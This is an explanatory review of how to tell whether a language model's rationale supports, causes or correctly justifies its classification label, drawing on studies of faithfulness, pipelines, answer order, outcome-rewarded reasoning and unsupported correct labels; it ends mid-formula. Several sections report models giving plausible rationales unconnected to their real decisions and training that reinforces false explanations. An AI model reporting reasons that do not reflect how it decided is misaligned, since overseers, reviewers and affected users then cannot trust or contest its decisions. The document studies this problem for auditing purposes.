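# Whether a model's rationale supports its classification decision, and how the link is measured

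## What it means for a rationale to support a classification

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, a spam filter sorts mail into "spam" and "not spam". The class the model picks is its label, or decision. A language model can also output a rationale, which is text offered as grounds for the label. An extractive rationale consists of passages quoted from the input, while a free-text rationale is in the model's own words. Either kind can fail to justify the label, or can justify it well but have nothing to do with how the model arrived at it.

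*Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (Elbakian and Carton, 2025) gives an invented example from content moderation. A user posts, "I just had some b----'n great barbecue from a new restaurant!" The platform forbids personal attacks, and the model wrongly labels the post "remove", although the swear word is only slang for "very". The model's free-text rationale is that the comment uses the swear word, which is a personal attack. This rationale shortens the slang adjective to the noun, which really is an insult. The extractive rationale is the quoted sentence. A reader who has only the free-text rationale has no basis for objecting to the label, because the comment might have insulted somebody, but the quotation shows that it attacks nobody.

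The quotation works better than the free text here partly because it is the whole comment. If the model had quoted only the swear word, the quotation would have helped the reader no more than the free text. The choice of quotation hardly matters for a one-line comment, since a reviewer can read the whole thing, but in a long thread or a scientific article it determines where the reviewer looks.

Quoting the input also doesn't work for every task. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) discusses natural language inference, where the model must judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one example, the first sentence describes a laughing child in a swing with a woman standing behind her, and the second describes a young mother playing with her daughter. The correct label is "neutral" (the second sentence neither follows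 from the first nor contradicts it) because the woman may not be a mother and the child may not be her daughter. Neither sentence states this, so a rationale has to explain it in its own words.

### Three questions about one rationale

People who ask whether a rationale is "good" may be asking any of these:

1. Does the rationale support the label?
2. Did what it cites lead the model to the label?
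3. Are the label and the evidence correct?

A rationale supports a label if it gives good grounds for choosing that label over another. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026), a study of models that judge whether images persuade, counts a rationale as supporting a decision if a reader can derive the decision from it. Support in this sense doesn't require the rationale to be correct. The free-text rationale for the barbecue comment is false, but it supports "remove" because removal would follow if the swear word were a personal attack. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) separates support from correctness by telling a second model to check whether a reviewer model's rationale agrees with its verdict on a piece of code, but not to judge whether the code is correct.

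A rationale is faithful if the material it cites led the model to its label, so faithfulness depends on causes inside the model. Correctness is judged against the right label for the input and the reference evidence, both of which are external to the model. The reference evidence consists of the passages that annotators or a validated procedure mark as bearing on that label.

Three variants of the barbecue case show that the answers can vary independently. In the first, the model removes the comment and gives the swear word as its reason, but it would have removed the comment without the swear word because it learned in training to treat any mention of a new restaurant as advertising. The rationale supports the label, but it names the wrong cause, and the comment should have stayed up.

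Now suppose the model removes the comment because of the swear word and would keep it if the word were absent. If it quotes "b----'n great barbecue" as its rationale, the rationale is faithful. But the quote doesn't justify removal, because praising a meal doesn't attack anyone, so the label is still wrong.

In the final variant, the model correctly keeps the comment and cites the right words, but adds that "b----'n great barbecue" insults the cook. If true, that would be a reason to remove the comment. This model also keeps every comment shorter than fifteen words, so the phrase played no part in its decision. The label and evidence are correct, but the rationale neither supports the label nor reports its cause. This variant requires a free-text rationale, because a purely extractive one that contains all the reference evidence for a correct label would almost certainly support it.

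In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) had models apply the social network Bluesky's policy to 4,000 real posts and, for some of them, give a short justification citing the relevant policy rules. One post aimed a crude sexual insult at Christ and at the reader. Gemma 4 labelled it "intolerance" and cited the Christian target, while Qwen 3.5 labelled it "rude" and cited the language. Each rationale supports its own model's label, but if the platform chose a single label for the post, at most one of the two would match it.

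Two of the researchers then reviewed the disagreements between these models. They judged which model had made the better decision and, separately, which had the better policy support for its own decision. Where one model chose "rude" and the other "safe", they agreed on the better-supported answer in 60% of cases but on the better decision in only 40%. So it can be easier to see which rationale fits its label than which label is right. Across all the disagreements, agreement was weak on both judgements. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance (1 is perfect, 0 is chance level), was 0.27 for decisions and 0.25 for policy support.

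In the study of persuasive images, three annotators judged whether the decision was derivable from the rationale and reached a Fleiss' kappa (a measure of agreement among more than two raters) of 0.996. The gap between this and the agreement in Majumdar and colleagues' study suggests that "support" covers two judgements of very different difficulty, although the tasks differ in many ways and Majumdar and colleagues looked only at contested posts. Readers can nearly always tell which label a text is arguing for, but careful people disagree about whether the argument is a good one under a policy of 177 rules.

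### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Much later work adopts this distinction. The paper points to systems in which a separate component, trained on explanations written by people, generates an explanation after the classifier has made its decision. The component learns to produce explanations that resemble human ones, but nothing in its training ties them to the classifier's reasoning.

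Mistaking a plausible explanation for a faithful one can do real damage. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's actual reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since an implausible one would at least put the judge on guard.

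Their argument also rules out several tempting ways of measuring faithfulness:

- Human ratings of explanation quality cannot establish it, because raters who already knew how the model reasoned would have no need of the explanation.
- Human-provided correct answers are no better. A faithful account of a bad decision ought to look bad: if the swear word triggered the removal of the barbecue comment, a faithful rationale cites the swear word, and an annotator comparing it with the correct evidence would mark it down.
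- Better performance by users does not show it either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and do better at their task, although no highlight ever reflects the model's reasoning.

They add that faithfulness is a matter of degree. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so there will always be an input on which it misrepresents the model. It is therefore useful to ask how faithful a method is for a particular model and particular inputs.

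Plausibility is also easy to confuse with support, but it depends on who reads the rationale, while support depends on the grounds. The free-text rationale for removing the barbecue comment is plausible to a supervisor who has not seen the comment but absurd to anyone who has. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, make the same point about medicine, where an explanation full of technical terms may convince a lay reader, while a doctor may spot flawed reasoning or invented content in it. They call language models' explanations of their own outputs highly plausible and questionably faithful, and cite studies in which people found such explanations persuasive even when the prediction was wrong.

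### Internal and external faithfulness

A rationale that a model writes on request is not guaranteed to be faithful, and whether it is faithful in a given case has to be tested. Elbakian and Carton go a little too far when they regard such rationales as intrinsically unfaithful because they are only more text generated alongside the label. More usefully, they divide faithfulness into two kinds, by analogy with the internal and external validity of experiments. Internal faithfulness concerns what the rationale reveals about how the model made its prediction, which is faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. External faithfulness concerns what the correctness of the rationale reveals about the correctness of the prediction.

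External faithfulness is a property of many decisions taken together. Suppose a model removes 100 comments, 20 of them wrongly, and gives a bad rationale for 20 of the removals. If 16 of the bad rationales accompany wrong removals, a removal with a bad rationale has an 80% chance of being wrong, against 5% (4 in 80) for one with a good rationale. If only 4 do, the chance is 20% either way, and reading rationales does not help a reviewer find mistakes. Elbakian and Carton measured the association between rationale quality and correct classification on five datasets with annotated evidence, and its strength varied widely among them.

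Neither kind of faithfulness guarantees the other. A model that removed comments only because the account was new, and always gave that reason, would be internally faithful. But its rationales would be equally bad for right and wrong removals, so they couldn't help a reviewer choose which ones to overturn. Conversely, if one program chose labels and an unrelated program chose quotations, both might make errors on the same difficult comments. A bad quotation would then be reasonable evidence of a bad label, even though neither affected the other.

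### Reviewing, contesting and auditing a decision

How much these distinctions matter depends on who reads the rationale. A reviewer with a queue of removals mainly needs external faithfulness, because they read rationales to find wrong labels faster than they could by redoing every case. An auditor looking for bias needs internal faithfulness, because a model that penalises a group of users can give an acceptable reason for each decision. A user whose comment was removed needs reasons specific enough to dispute.

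The number of such people is growing. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings*, relays a report that language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of Meta's review requests by June 2026, with a goal of 90% or more for some types of violation by the end of the year. Meta says that its models make 13% fewer errors than human reviewers. That average is little help to someone disputing a single decision, who has only the stated reason to judge it by.

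In October 2026 Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, for about 90 minutes during a national day of action. A Meta vice president first attributed the suspension to an abnormal volume of posts, shares or comments. A day later he said instead that security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts. Either reason could support a suspension, but an outsider cannot tell from the wording which of them, if either, caused this one. The same difficulty arises when the reasons come from a classifier rather than a spokesman.

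European law touches on all three questions. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, in the text from the Council of the EU, requires hosting services to give users a statement of reasons when they remove or restrict content. The statement must include the facts and circumstances "relied on in taking the decision", which concerns faithfulness, and explain why the content is incompatible with the rule, which concerns support. It must also be precise enough for the user to seek redress effectively, and so to argue that the decision was incorrect. Article 20 requires online platforms to decide complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and not solely by automated means. The Court of Justice of the EU applied similar reasoning to data protection in 2025, in a dispute between Dun & Bradstreet and a customer affected by its automated decision-making. The company had to describe the procedure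 and principles "actually applied", so a plausible account of how such a system might work would not be enough.

Online platforms must send their statements of reasons to a public database, but according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the database does not hold the moderated content. This limits what outside auditors can check. An auditor could read that a comment contained a personal attack and confirm that this would be grounds for removal, but without seeing the comment, could not discover that it was about barbecue. The FAQ describes a separate procedure for researchers to request access to the content.

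The evidence therefore has to fit the question. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, argues this for language models that predict and explain human choices. Accurate predictions show that a model can predict, and plausible rationales show that it can write plausible rationales. A good predictor followed by a persuasive narrator would succeed at both without having identified why anyone chose anything. The same discipline carries over to a classifier's account of its own labels:

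| Question | Kind of test that can answer it | Evidence that cannot settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the rationale support the label? | A person or a second model infers a label from the rationale | The accuracy of the label |
| Did what it cites lead the model to the label? | Changes to the input, or measurements inside the model | Human ratings of the rationale |
| Are the label and the evidence correct? | Comparison with reference labels and reference evidence | Agreement between the rationale and the label |

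## How models produce a label and a rationale, and why the two can differ

The order in which a model produces its label and rationale limits what each can depend on. If x is the input, y the label and r the rationale, then p(y|x) is the probability that the model outputs y after reading x, and p(r|x,y) is the probability that it writes r after reading x and outputting y. Training also matters, because a model can learn not to use its rationale even when the rationale is in its context.

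### Pipelines

A pipeline consists of two models. The first reads the input x and writes a rationale r, and the second reads only the rationale and picks a label y, so the system computes p(r|x)p(y|r). Researchers have described pipelines as faithful by construction because the second model can base its label only on the rationale.

In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) built an early pipeline with free-text rationales for natural language inference. They had collected human explanations for a dataset of 570,000 sentence pairs, and they first tested whether a classifier could identify the label from the human explanation alone. It got 96.83% of labels right, but they warn that explanations won't identify the label in general. For example, "A woman is a person" explains why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park", but it explains equally well why it contradicts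 "There is no person in the park", so a model given only that explanation could not tell which label applies.

Wiegreffe and colleagues later ran the experiments that did most to weaken the case for free-text pipelines. They used T5-Base, a language model with 220 million parameters (tiny by current standards), on Camburu and colleagues' dataset, E-SNLI, and on two versions of CoS-E, a set of commonsense questions with human explanations. Version 1.0 offers three possible answers per question and version 1.11 offers five. They trained a labelling model on human rationales, then gave it rationales from different sources and counted how often it recovered the correct label:

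| Source of the rationale | E-SNLI | CoS-E v1.0 | CoS-E v1.11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 97.67% | 84.84% | 68.63% |
| Joint model (trained on labels and rationales) | 90.52% | 62.00% | 53.15% |
| Pipeline (first model trained on rationales only) | 89.11% | 53.47% | 45.45% |

The pipeline's first model never trains on labels, but it must implicitly pick a label before it can write a rationale for it, and on CoS-E it picked badly. The gap on E-SNLI is much smaller, perhaps because E-SNLI has about 549,000 training examples for three labels, while CoS-E v1.0 has 7,610 examples and thousands of different answers. On CoS-E v1.0, when the labelling model also had the question, adding a pipeline rationale lowered its accuracy by 12 points and a joint-model rationale lowered it by 6, while a human rationale raised it by 21.

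The other experiment is more damaging because it used only human rationales, so its result doesn't come from bad model-written rationales, which a stronger model might fix. Wiegreffe and colleagues compared a labelling model that read only the rationale with one that also read the input. Adding the input raised accuracy from 97.67% to 98.72% on E-SNLI, from 84.84% to 90.42% on CoS-E v1.0, and from 68.63% to 80.84% on CoS-E v1.11.

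One question in CoS-E is what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, and the options are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The human rationale, written to be read alongside the question, is that a hamburger with friends usually indicates a good time. A labelling model that isn't given the question has to find the option that best matches "a good time", which is a different task from answering the question. This is less of a problem in e-SNLI, probably because Camburu and colleagues asked annotators for explanations that make sense on their own, such as "Anyone can knit, not just women".

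A pipeline therefore needs p(y|x,r) = p(y|r), meaning that once the rationale r is known, the rest of the input x must add no information about the label y. Where that fails, the labelling model has to guess from the wording of the rationale or the options. The label still depends on the rationale's text, as the pipeline is designed to ensure, but the reasons a reader finds there are no longer enough to explain the label.

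The construction also doesn't explain why the first model wrote its rationale. Suppose that model has learned to write "this comment attacks someone" whenever a comment mentions a new restaurant. It writes that sentence about the barbecue comment, and the labelling model reads the sentence and outputs "remove". The label follows entirely from the rationale, but the rationale doesn't mention the restaurant that triggered it. Missing information is less of a problem for extractive pipelines on simpler tasks, since people can often label a document correctly from a well-chosen excerpt. But the excerpt still doesn't show why the first model selected it.

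### Joint models and imitated explanations

A joint model produces both outputs from one network. In Camburu and colleagues' version, an encoder turns the two sentences into a list of numbers. A classifier computes the label from these numbers, and a decoder uses the same numbers, plus the label, to write the explanation. Training minimises

αL(label) + (1 − α)L(explanation),

where each L is the negative log probability of the correct label or of the human explanation, and α sets the balance (0.6 worked best). Nothing in this sum rewards a connection between the two outputs. The shared encoder makes one likely, but Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that a large network could learn both tasks well without relying on shared information. They found some reassurance in the fact that noise in the input spoiled labels and rationales at about the same level.

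Shortcuts can make labels much easier to get right than explanations. Camburu and colleagues trained one model to predict labels and another to write explanations, giving both only the second sentence of each pair. On the first 100 test examples, the models got 66 labels right but only about 7 explanations. The label model could often guess correctly because words such as "nobody" and "sleeping" appear mostly in contradictions, an accident of how people wrote the dataset. But annotators explaining a contradiction had to highlight words in both sentences and use them in the explanation. A model trained to produce both a label and an explanation could therefore predict "contradiction" from the word "nobody" and still write about both sentences, because the human explanations it imitated did so.

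Imitation causes a further problem when the label is wrong. The human explanations were all written for correct labels, and Camburu and colleagues gave the decoder the correct label throughout training. In use, the decoder gets the label the classifier predicts, right or wrong. Hasan, Bashier and colleagues (2025), in *Reason2Decide*, call this mismatch exposure bias. They used notes from a Canadian telephone health line, from which the model must choose one of 12 recommendations, ranging from home care to the emergency department. One comparison model, trained on labels and rationales as separate tasks, wrote that an infant's gasping episodes "require immediate evaluation" and then recommended seeing a physician within 24 hours.

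Their remedy has two stages. A T5 model first learns only to write rationales, and then learns to predict labels and to write rationales for a given label. For the first 5% of the second stage, the given label is always the correct one. After that, the model's own prediction replaces it with a probability π that rises with the training step t:

π = (t − 0.05T) / 0.60T, up to a maximum of 0.9,

where T is the total number of steps. In a run of 10,000 steps, π reaches 0.5 at step 3,500 and 0.9 at step 5,900.

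This method produces the mismatch it is supposed to fix, because the model always learns to write the reference rationale, which defends the correct label. Suppose the model predicts "see a physician within 24 hours" for an infant who should go to the emergency department. Training then gives it this wrong label and rewards it for explaining why the infant needs immediate care. The model therefore learns to explain the correct label whatever label it is given.

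The results don't settle whether this happens. A language model judge scored how well each rationale justified the predicted recommendation, on a scale of 1 to 5. With T5-Base, Reason2Decide scored 4.37, against 4.05 and 4.09 for two versions of the comparison method. But Reason2Decide also predicted labels more accurately, and a rationale written for the correct label justifies the prediction better when the prediction is correct. When Hasan and colleagues removed the gradual switch to predicted labels, the F1 score for labels (which combines precision and recall) fell from 59.92 to 57.28, while the two scores for rationales barely changed. Those two scores measure similarity to the reference rationale, so they can't show whether the switch tied rationales to predicted labels. The comparison doesn't include the judge's score, which would have been more informative.

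### Label first and rationale first

A general-purpose language model needs no special architecture to produce a label y and a rationale r for an input x, because the prompt can ask for them in either order. The model computes p(y|x)p(r|x,y) if the label comes first and p(r|x)p(y|x,r) if the rationale comes first. These products can differ because the two prompts lead the model to different distributions over pairs of labels and rationales. The chain rule guarantees that they are equal only when both come from the same distribution.

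When a model writes the label before the rationale, the text of the rationale can't affect the label. The label is already in the model's context when it writes the rationale, so the rationale will usually support that label. But the rationale may leave out the cue that led the model to the label.

A rationale written after the label can still be faithful in the sense used so far, which is that it accurately describes how the model decided. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, call this explanatory faithfulness and distinguish it from causal faithfulness, where the label depends on the text of the reasoning. Only reasoning written before the label can be causally faithful.

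With the rationale first, the label can depend on the rationale. But the model still has the input in view, so it can also compute the label directly from the input and ignore what it has just written. (A pipeline prevents this by hiding the input.) Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose a model that labels the barbecue comment straight away gives "remove" a probability of 0.7. Asked for a rationale first, it writes that the swear word is an attack with probability 0.4, or that it is harmless slang with probability 0.6. If it then removes the comment with probability 0.95 after the first rationale and 0.1 after the second, the overall probability of removal is

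0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.44.

The rationale strongly affects the label here, and changing the order changes which label is more likely. Suppose instead that the probability of removal is 0.7 after either rationale. The order then doesn't affect the label, but in 42% of runs (0.6 × 0.7) the model calls the word harmless and still removes the comment.

Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct recent experiment on order in *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*. They gave models that read images and text the same prompts, swapping only the order of answer and rationale. They argue that if explanations reflect the model's reasoning, the order should have little effect on the answer, and they use agreement between the orders as a measure of faithfulness. The invented numbers suggest a problem with this measure, because a model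 that ignores its rationales altogether would score very well on it.

Their own results include a similar case. On one task, LLaVA, a 7-billion-parameter model, had to choose which of two images matched a caption, and it nearly always chose the first. When the second image was correct, the model's accuracy was 0.8% in both orders, and its answers in the two orders agreed 98.7% of the time.

Disagreement is easier to interpret, since it at least shows that the order affected the answer. Liang and colleagues also tested Qwen-2.5-VL, a stronger model of the same size, on judging whether an image supports, contradicts or leaves open a sentence. For contradictions, its F1 score was 79.2 with the rationale first and 52.1 with the answer first, and the two answers differed in 41.9% of cases. For neutral cases, the F1 scores were almost equal, at 55.1 and 54.1, but the answers still differed in about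 30% of cases. Similar F1 scores can therefore hide many individual decisions that depend on the order.

Liang and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on both orders, using rationales that Qwen had generated after being given the correct answer. Agreement on contradictions rose to 93.5%. Some of that rise would occur without a better link between answers and rationales, because F1 reached 87.4 and 88.4, and two sets of mostly correct answers will mostly agree.

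It might seem that writing the rationale first should at least make labels better. The evidence for this is mixed:

- Camburu and colleagues' best pipeline scored 81.71% on labels, against 83.96% for their joint model. Of the explanations that accompanied correct labels in the joint model, 34.68% were correct, while the pipeline got 64.27% of its explanations right. But they had selected the pipeline for the quality of its explanations and the joint model for its labels, and the best pipeline also had an attention mechanism that the joint model lacked. Without it the figure was 49.8%.
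- Siegel and colleagues ran 75 models in both orders on three datasets. Explaining first tended to make the models more confident in their labels, but a more confident label isn't necessarily a more accurate one.
- Elbakian and Carton found that GPT-4 was mostly slightly more accurate with the label first, while the order made no significant difference to Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Order probably matters most in tasks that a model can't do without intermediate steps. In an extreme case from *Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models* (2025), models had to classify examples by calculating a logistic regression. With the regression's parameters in the prompt, explanations reached the right class almost every time because they carried out the calculation, while direct answers were no better than random guesses. The same model could thus give one class as its answer and argue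 for another in its explanation. When it reasoned first and based both outputs on that reasoning, the errors in answers and explanations almost coincided.

Many current models work in this last way, reasoning at length before they write the reply that the user sees. If z is the reasoning, the model computes p(z|x)p(y|x,z)p(r|x,y,z). A reply that starts with the label is not label-first in the earlier sense, because the label may depend on z. The rationale in the reply is separate from z and may leave out the part of z that affected the label.

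### Training that rewards only the final answer

Models usually learn to reason like this by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes reasoning and an answer, and a program sets the reward by checking whether the answer is correct. A common version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model write several responses to each question. It scores each response by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two of four responses are correct and earn 1 while the others earn 0, the scores are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training then makes every part of a response more likely if its score is positive and less likely if it is negative.

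Suppose the four responses are about the barbecue comment, whose correct label is "keep". In one response, the model explains that the swear word is slang, then outputs "remove". In another, it claims that the comment insults the cook, then outputs "keep". GRPO discourages the sound explanation and reinforces the false one. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models*, describe both mismatches in models that answer multiple-choice questions about images and videos. In one such model, 18.4% of responses to a video benchmark combined correct reasoning with a wrong answer, and 2.5% combined wrong reasoning with a correct answer.

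They also measured how often the answer followed from the reasoning, with GPT-4o-mini as judge. GRPO lowered this rate from 85.2% to 81.3% on a mathematics benchmark and from 82.3% to 79.7% on the video benchmark. Human experts who checked 50 responses from each benchmark also found declines, but only by three responses in mathematics and two in video. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) gives stronger evidence that the problem grows during training. On average across five benchmarks, training on answers alone raised accuracy while mismatches between reasoning and answers became more common.

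The mismatches take several forms. In *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025), a model trained this way reasons that something "rings three times" and then answers 2. *CLARity* (2025) calls this kind of mismatch a dissociated answer. It also describes cases where the model rules out every option in its reasoning and then picks one, and cases where it accepts several options but gives only some of them in its answer.

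A model can also write reasoning that agrees with its answer but contributes nothing to it. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on 40 reasoning tasks and tracked whether its reasoning affected the answer and whether the reasoning was complete. They tested the effect on the answer by cutting the reasoning off at successive points and checking how far the probability of the final answer changed. They tested completeness by removing the answer from the reasoning and asking a second model to solve the problem from what remained, with and without the original question. The completeness test checks the condition that pipelines depend on, which is that the input adds nothing once the rationale is known.

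The reasoning's effect on the answer declined in 19 of the 40 tasks, and in some of these the answer was effectively fixed before the reasoning began. Completeness declined in 17 tasks. Yu and colleagues suspected that the model didn't need to reason on many of these tasks, so they trained another copy to answer directly. This copy was about as accurate as the reasoning model on tasks where both completeness and the reasoning's effect ended up low. On the rest, the reasoning model was 18 percentage points more accurate.

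The reward may let rationales drift from the labels they are meant to explain, because if a model can find the answer without its reasoning, the reasoning can contain almost anything without lowering the reward. Classification may be especially prone to this, since models can often label a short comment well without writing anything first.

Training can improve both properties. On eight of the worst tasks, Yu and colleagues first trained the model to imitate 64 worked solutions from a stronger model, then rewarded correct answers as before. The second model gave the same answer with and without the question about 65% of the time, compared with under 10% without the worked solutions. Adding either property to the reward also helped, with little or no loss of accuracy. Because a model could raise its completeness reward just by copying the question into its reasoning, they repeated the measurement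 after removing paraphrases of the question and still found an improvement.

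## Correct labels without supporting evidence

A model can assign the correct label even when nothing in its input supports that label. Accuracy doesn't detect these cases because it only measures whether the model's label matches the reference label.

*Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) isolates this problem using prompts that omit a value the model needs and could look up. Each prompt has two hidden versions, and the same answer is right in one and wrong in the other. In 64 cases where the model needed more evidence, it answered 21 times without getting it. Eleven of these answers were right and ten were wrong, so counting errors would have found only ten of the 21 guesses. A control program then used only the visible information to detect the unsupported answers and requested the missing evidence. Correct answers rose from 54 to 64, while supported answers rose from 43 to 64.

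### How models get labels right without evidence

In ordinary classification tasks, a model that lacks evidence can often do much better than this. The simplest reason is base rates. *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence* (Nayakanti, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses ContractNLI, a dataset in which a model decides whether a contract supports, contradicts or doesn't mention a statement. Every contract is paired with the same 17 statements. Always choosing the most common label gets 46.3% right, and a lookup based only on the statement gets 65.9%. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen model that read the contracts got 74.7%.

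A classifier can reach correct labels through shortcuts that are hard to spot. Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026), in *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, trained classifiers to detect depression from interviews, giving some only the participant's words and others only the interviewer's. On an Italian dataset, one type of classifier reached an F1 score of 0.79 from the participants' words and 0.98 from the interviewers'. On two English datasets, another type relied heavily on a few questions, such as whether the participant still goes to therapy, because interviewers choose their next question based on the participant's previous answer. But on the test set of one English dataset, the first type scored higher from the participants' words (0.68) than from the interviewers' (0.53).

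A model can also use background knowledge to answer correctly when the context lacks the necessary evidence. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call a context sufficient if it contains enough information for a definite answer to the question. The leading models of the time answered 35–62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient. Some of these correct answers remained after Joren and colleagues excluded questions that the model could answer with no context, so a model may sometimes reach the correct answer by combining partial information with memory.

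Finally, the reference label may rest on information that the model never receives. In depression datasets, the label often comes from a questionnaire, and a participant can report poor sleep there without mentioning it in the interview. If a model that reads only the interview predicts a sleep problem, its prediction is correct but has no supporting evidence.

### The EviDial benchmark

*EVIDIAL* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often correct labels lack supporting evidence. Its benchmark covers eight symptoms for each of 343 participants, for a total of 2,744 participant-symptom pairs. Chinese psychiatric interviews supplied 72 of the participants, and the other 271 came from E-DAIC, one of the English datasets that Watawana and colleagues studied. A pair is labelled "symptom" if the participant scored above zero for that symptom on a clinical scale, and "no symptom" otherwise.

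Four rules decide which statements in an interview count as evidence:

- **Subject.** The statement must be about the participant. A mother's insomnia doesn't count.
- **Time.** It must concern the period that the clinical scale asks about, which excludes insomnia in college.
- **Scope.** It must cover the relevant parts of the symptom. One part is enough to establish the symptom, but ruling it out takes evidence on every part.
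- **Withdrawal.** A later retraction cancels an earlier statement. If a participant complains of sleeping badly this week and then corrects this to last month, the complaint no longer counts.

Each pair falls into one of four states, depending on its surviving statements. Evidence is *absent* if no statement survives, even if the participant talked about sleep at length. It is *partial* if the statements are compatible with both labels, *conflicting* if they are compatible with neither, and *sufficient* if they are compatible with exactly one.

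By this standard, evidence was absent for 42.6% of pairs and partial for 40.2%, so 82.8% lacked sufficient evidence before any model made a prediction. Evidence was sufficient for 74.1% of the pairs from the Chinese interviews but only 1.9% of those from E-DAIC, which supplies 79% of all pairs. One possible reason is that E-DAIC's official transcripts contain only the participant's side, as Watawana and colleagues point out. Without the question, a reader can't tell what the answer "no" denies. The gap could also come from differences in language, clinical scale or type of interview, or from Xu and colleagues' use of a language model to reformat the E-DAIC transcripts without checking that it preserved their meaning.

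Two measures describe a model's correct predictions. Let U be the number of correct predictions with absent, partial or conflicting evidence, and D the number where sufficient evidence points to the opposite label. N is the number of planned predictions and C the number of correct ones. R and R_c are the numbers of predictions, and of correct predictions, for which the state of the evidence is unresolved. Then

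unsupported-correct rate = (U + D) / (N − R)

unsupported share of correct predictions = (U + D) / (C − R_c).

Xu and colleagues call the second measure "hit caliber". In one test, they asked the model Qwen-plus directly about 87 pairs and let it abstain. It answered 69 and got 52 of those right (75.4%). Of the 52 correct predictions, 43 were unsupported, and no pair was unresolved. The unsupported-correct rate was therefore 43/87 = 0.494, and the unsupported share was 43/52 = 0.827.

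The two measures can move in opposite directions. Gemini-2.5-flash-lite had the same scores as Qwen-plus when asked directly. When Xu and colleagues had it list its evidence, classify the state of that evidence and then give a label, its unsupported-correct rate fell to 0.356, but its unsupported share rose to 0.969. The lower rate did not mean better support, since the model got only 32 labels right and 31 of those were unsupported.

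### Demanding quotations and allowing abstention

Xu and colleagues also tried a prompt that required the model to quote decisive evidence from the participant and check the quotation's subject, time and scope. This can't help when the interview lacks such evidence, and it did not consistently lower the unsupported-correct rate. Across three models, the rate was 0.471–0.540, compared with 0.483–0.494 with the direct prompt.

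Another prompt told the model to check whether the interview was sufficient and to abstain if it wasn't. The unsupported-correct rate fell to between 0.207 and 0.402, but the models now answered only 34.5–67.8% of the pairs, and 69.2–77.8% of their correct predictions were still unsupported. Xu and colleagues conclude that better prompting trades unsupported correct labels for abstentions. The counts behind these rates are a little more encouraging:

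| Model | Unsupported correct, direct prompt | Supported correct, direct prompt | Unsupported correct, with check | Supported correct, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 43 | 9 | 18 | 8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 42 | 10 | 35 | 10 |
| Qwen-plus | 43 | 9 | 21 | 7 |

The check removed many unsupported labels and hardly any supported ones. Gemini's errors also fell from 30 to 4, although it answered only 30 pairs instead of 82. These are single runs with small models, so a difference of one or two supported labels means little. Still, the models seem to have had some ability to tell when the evidence was thin, which they didn't use until prompted.

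### What the unsupported share can't tell

Most of the unsupported share of 0.827 comes from the dataset rather than the model. Of the 2,744 pairs, 468 have sufficient evidence, always in favour of "symptom", but 100 of these are labelled "no symptom". That leaves 368 pairs where the evidence supports the label, so a classifier that matched every label would have an unsupported share of about 0.87, however well it used the evidence. The result therefore doesn't show that models ignore evidence. *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks* (Ishikawa and Duke, 2026) even found that text classifiers' scores on E-DAIC rose sharply on passages dense with symptoms, though it tested different models.

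The reference contains no pair with sufficient evidence for "no symptom", so every correct "no symptom" prediction counts as unsupported, even if the participant denied the symptom. This is partly because the scope rule makes denials hard to establish, and partly because the language models that judged the evidence missed some clear denials. When Xu and colleagues inserted a clear denial into interviews, a Gemini judge recognised sufficient evidence against the symptom in 10 of 16 valid judgements, and a Claude judge in none of 5. But the strict treatment of denials can't explain the whole gap, since 76.0% of pairs labelled "symptom" also lacked sufficient evidence.

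With the direct prompt, all three models were correct on the same 42 pairs. In 6 of these, the reference evidence pointed to the opposite label, so it conflicted with both the clinical score and the models' answers. The score and the models may have been right for reasons outside the interview, or the reference evidence may be wrong.

### Auditing the judges

There were no reference labels for the state of the evidence, so Xu and colleagues created them from the votes of three language models. Each pair received fewer than two valid votes on average, and a statistical model inferred the most likely state from those votes.

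They also audited an earlier panel of five judges, who agreed unanimously on 73.1% of cases. To estimate how much independent information the panel provided, they used the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λs are the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix of the judges' votes. If all k judges correlate equally, at ρ, this becomes

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ²),

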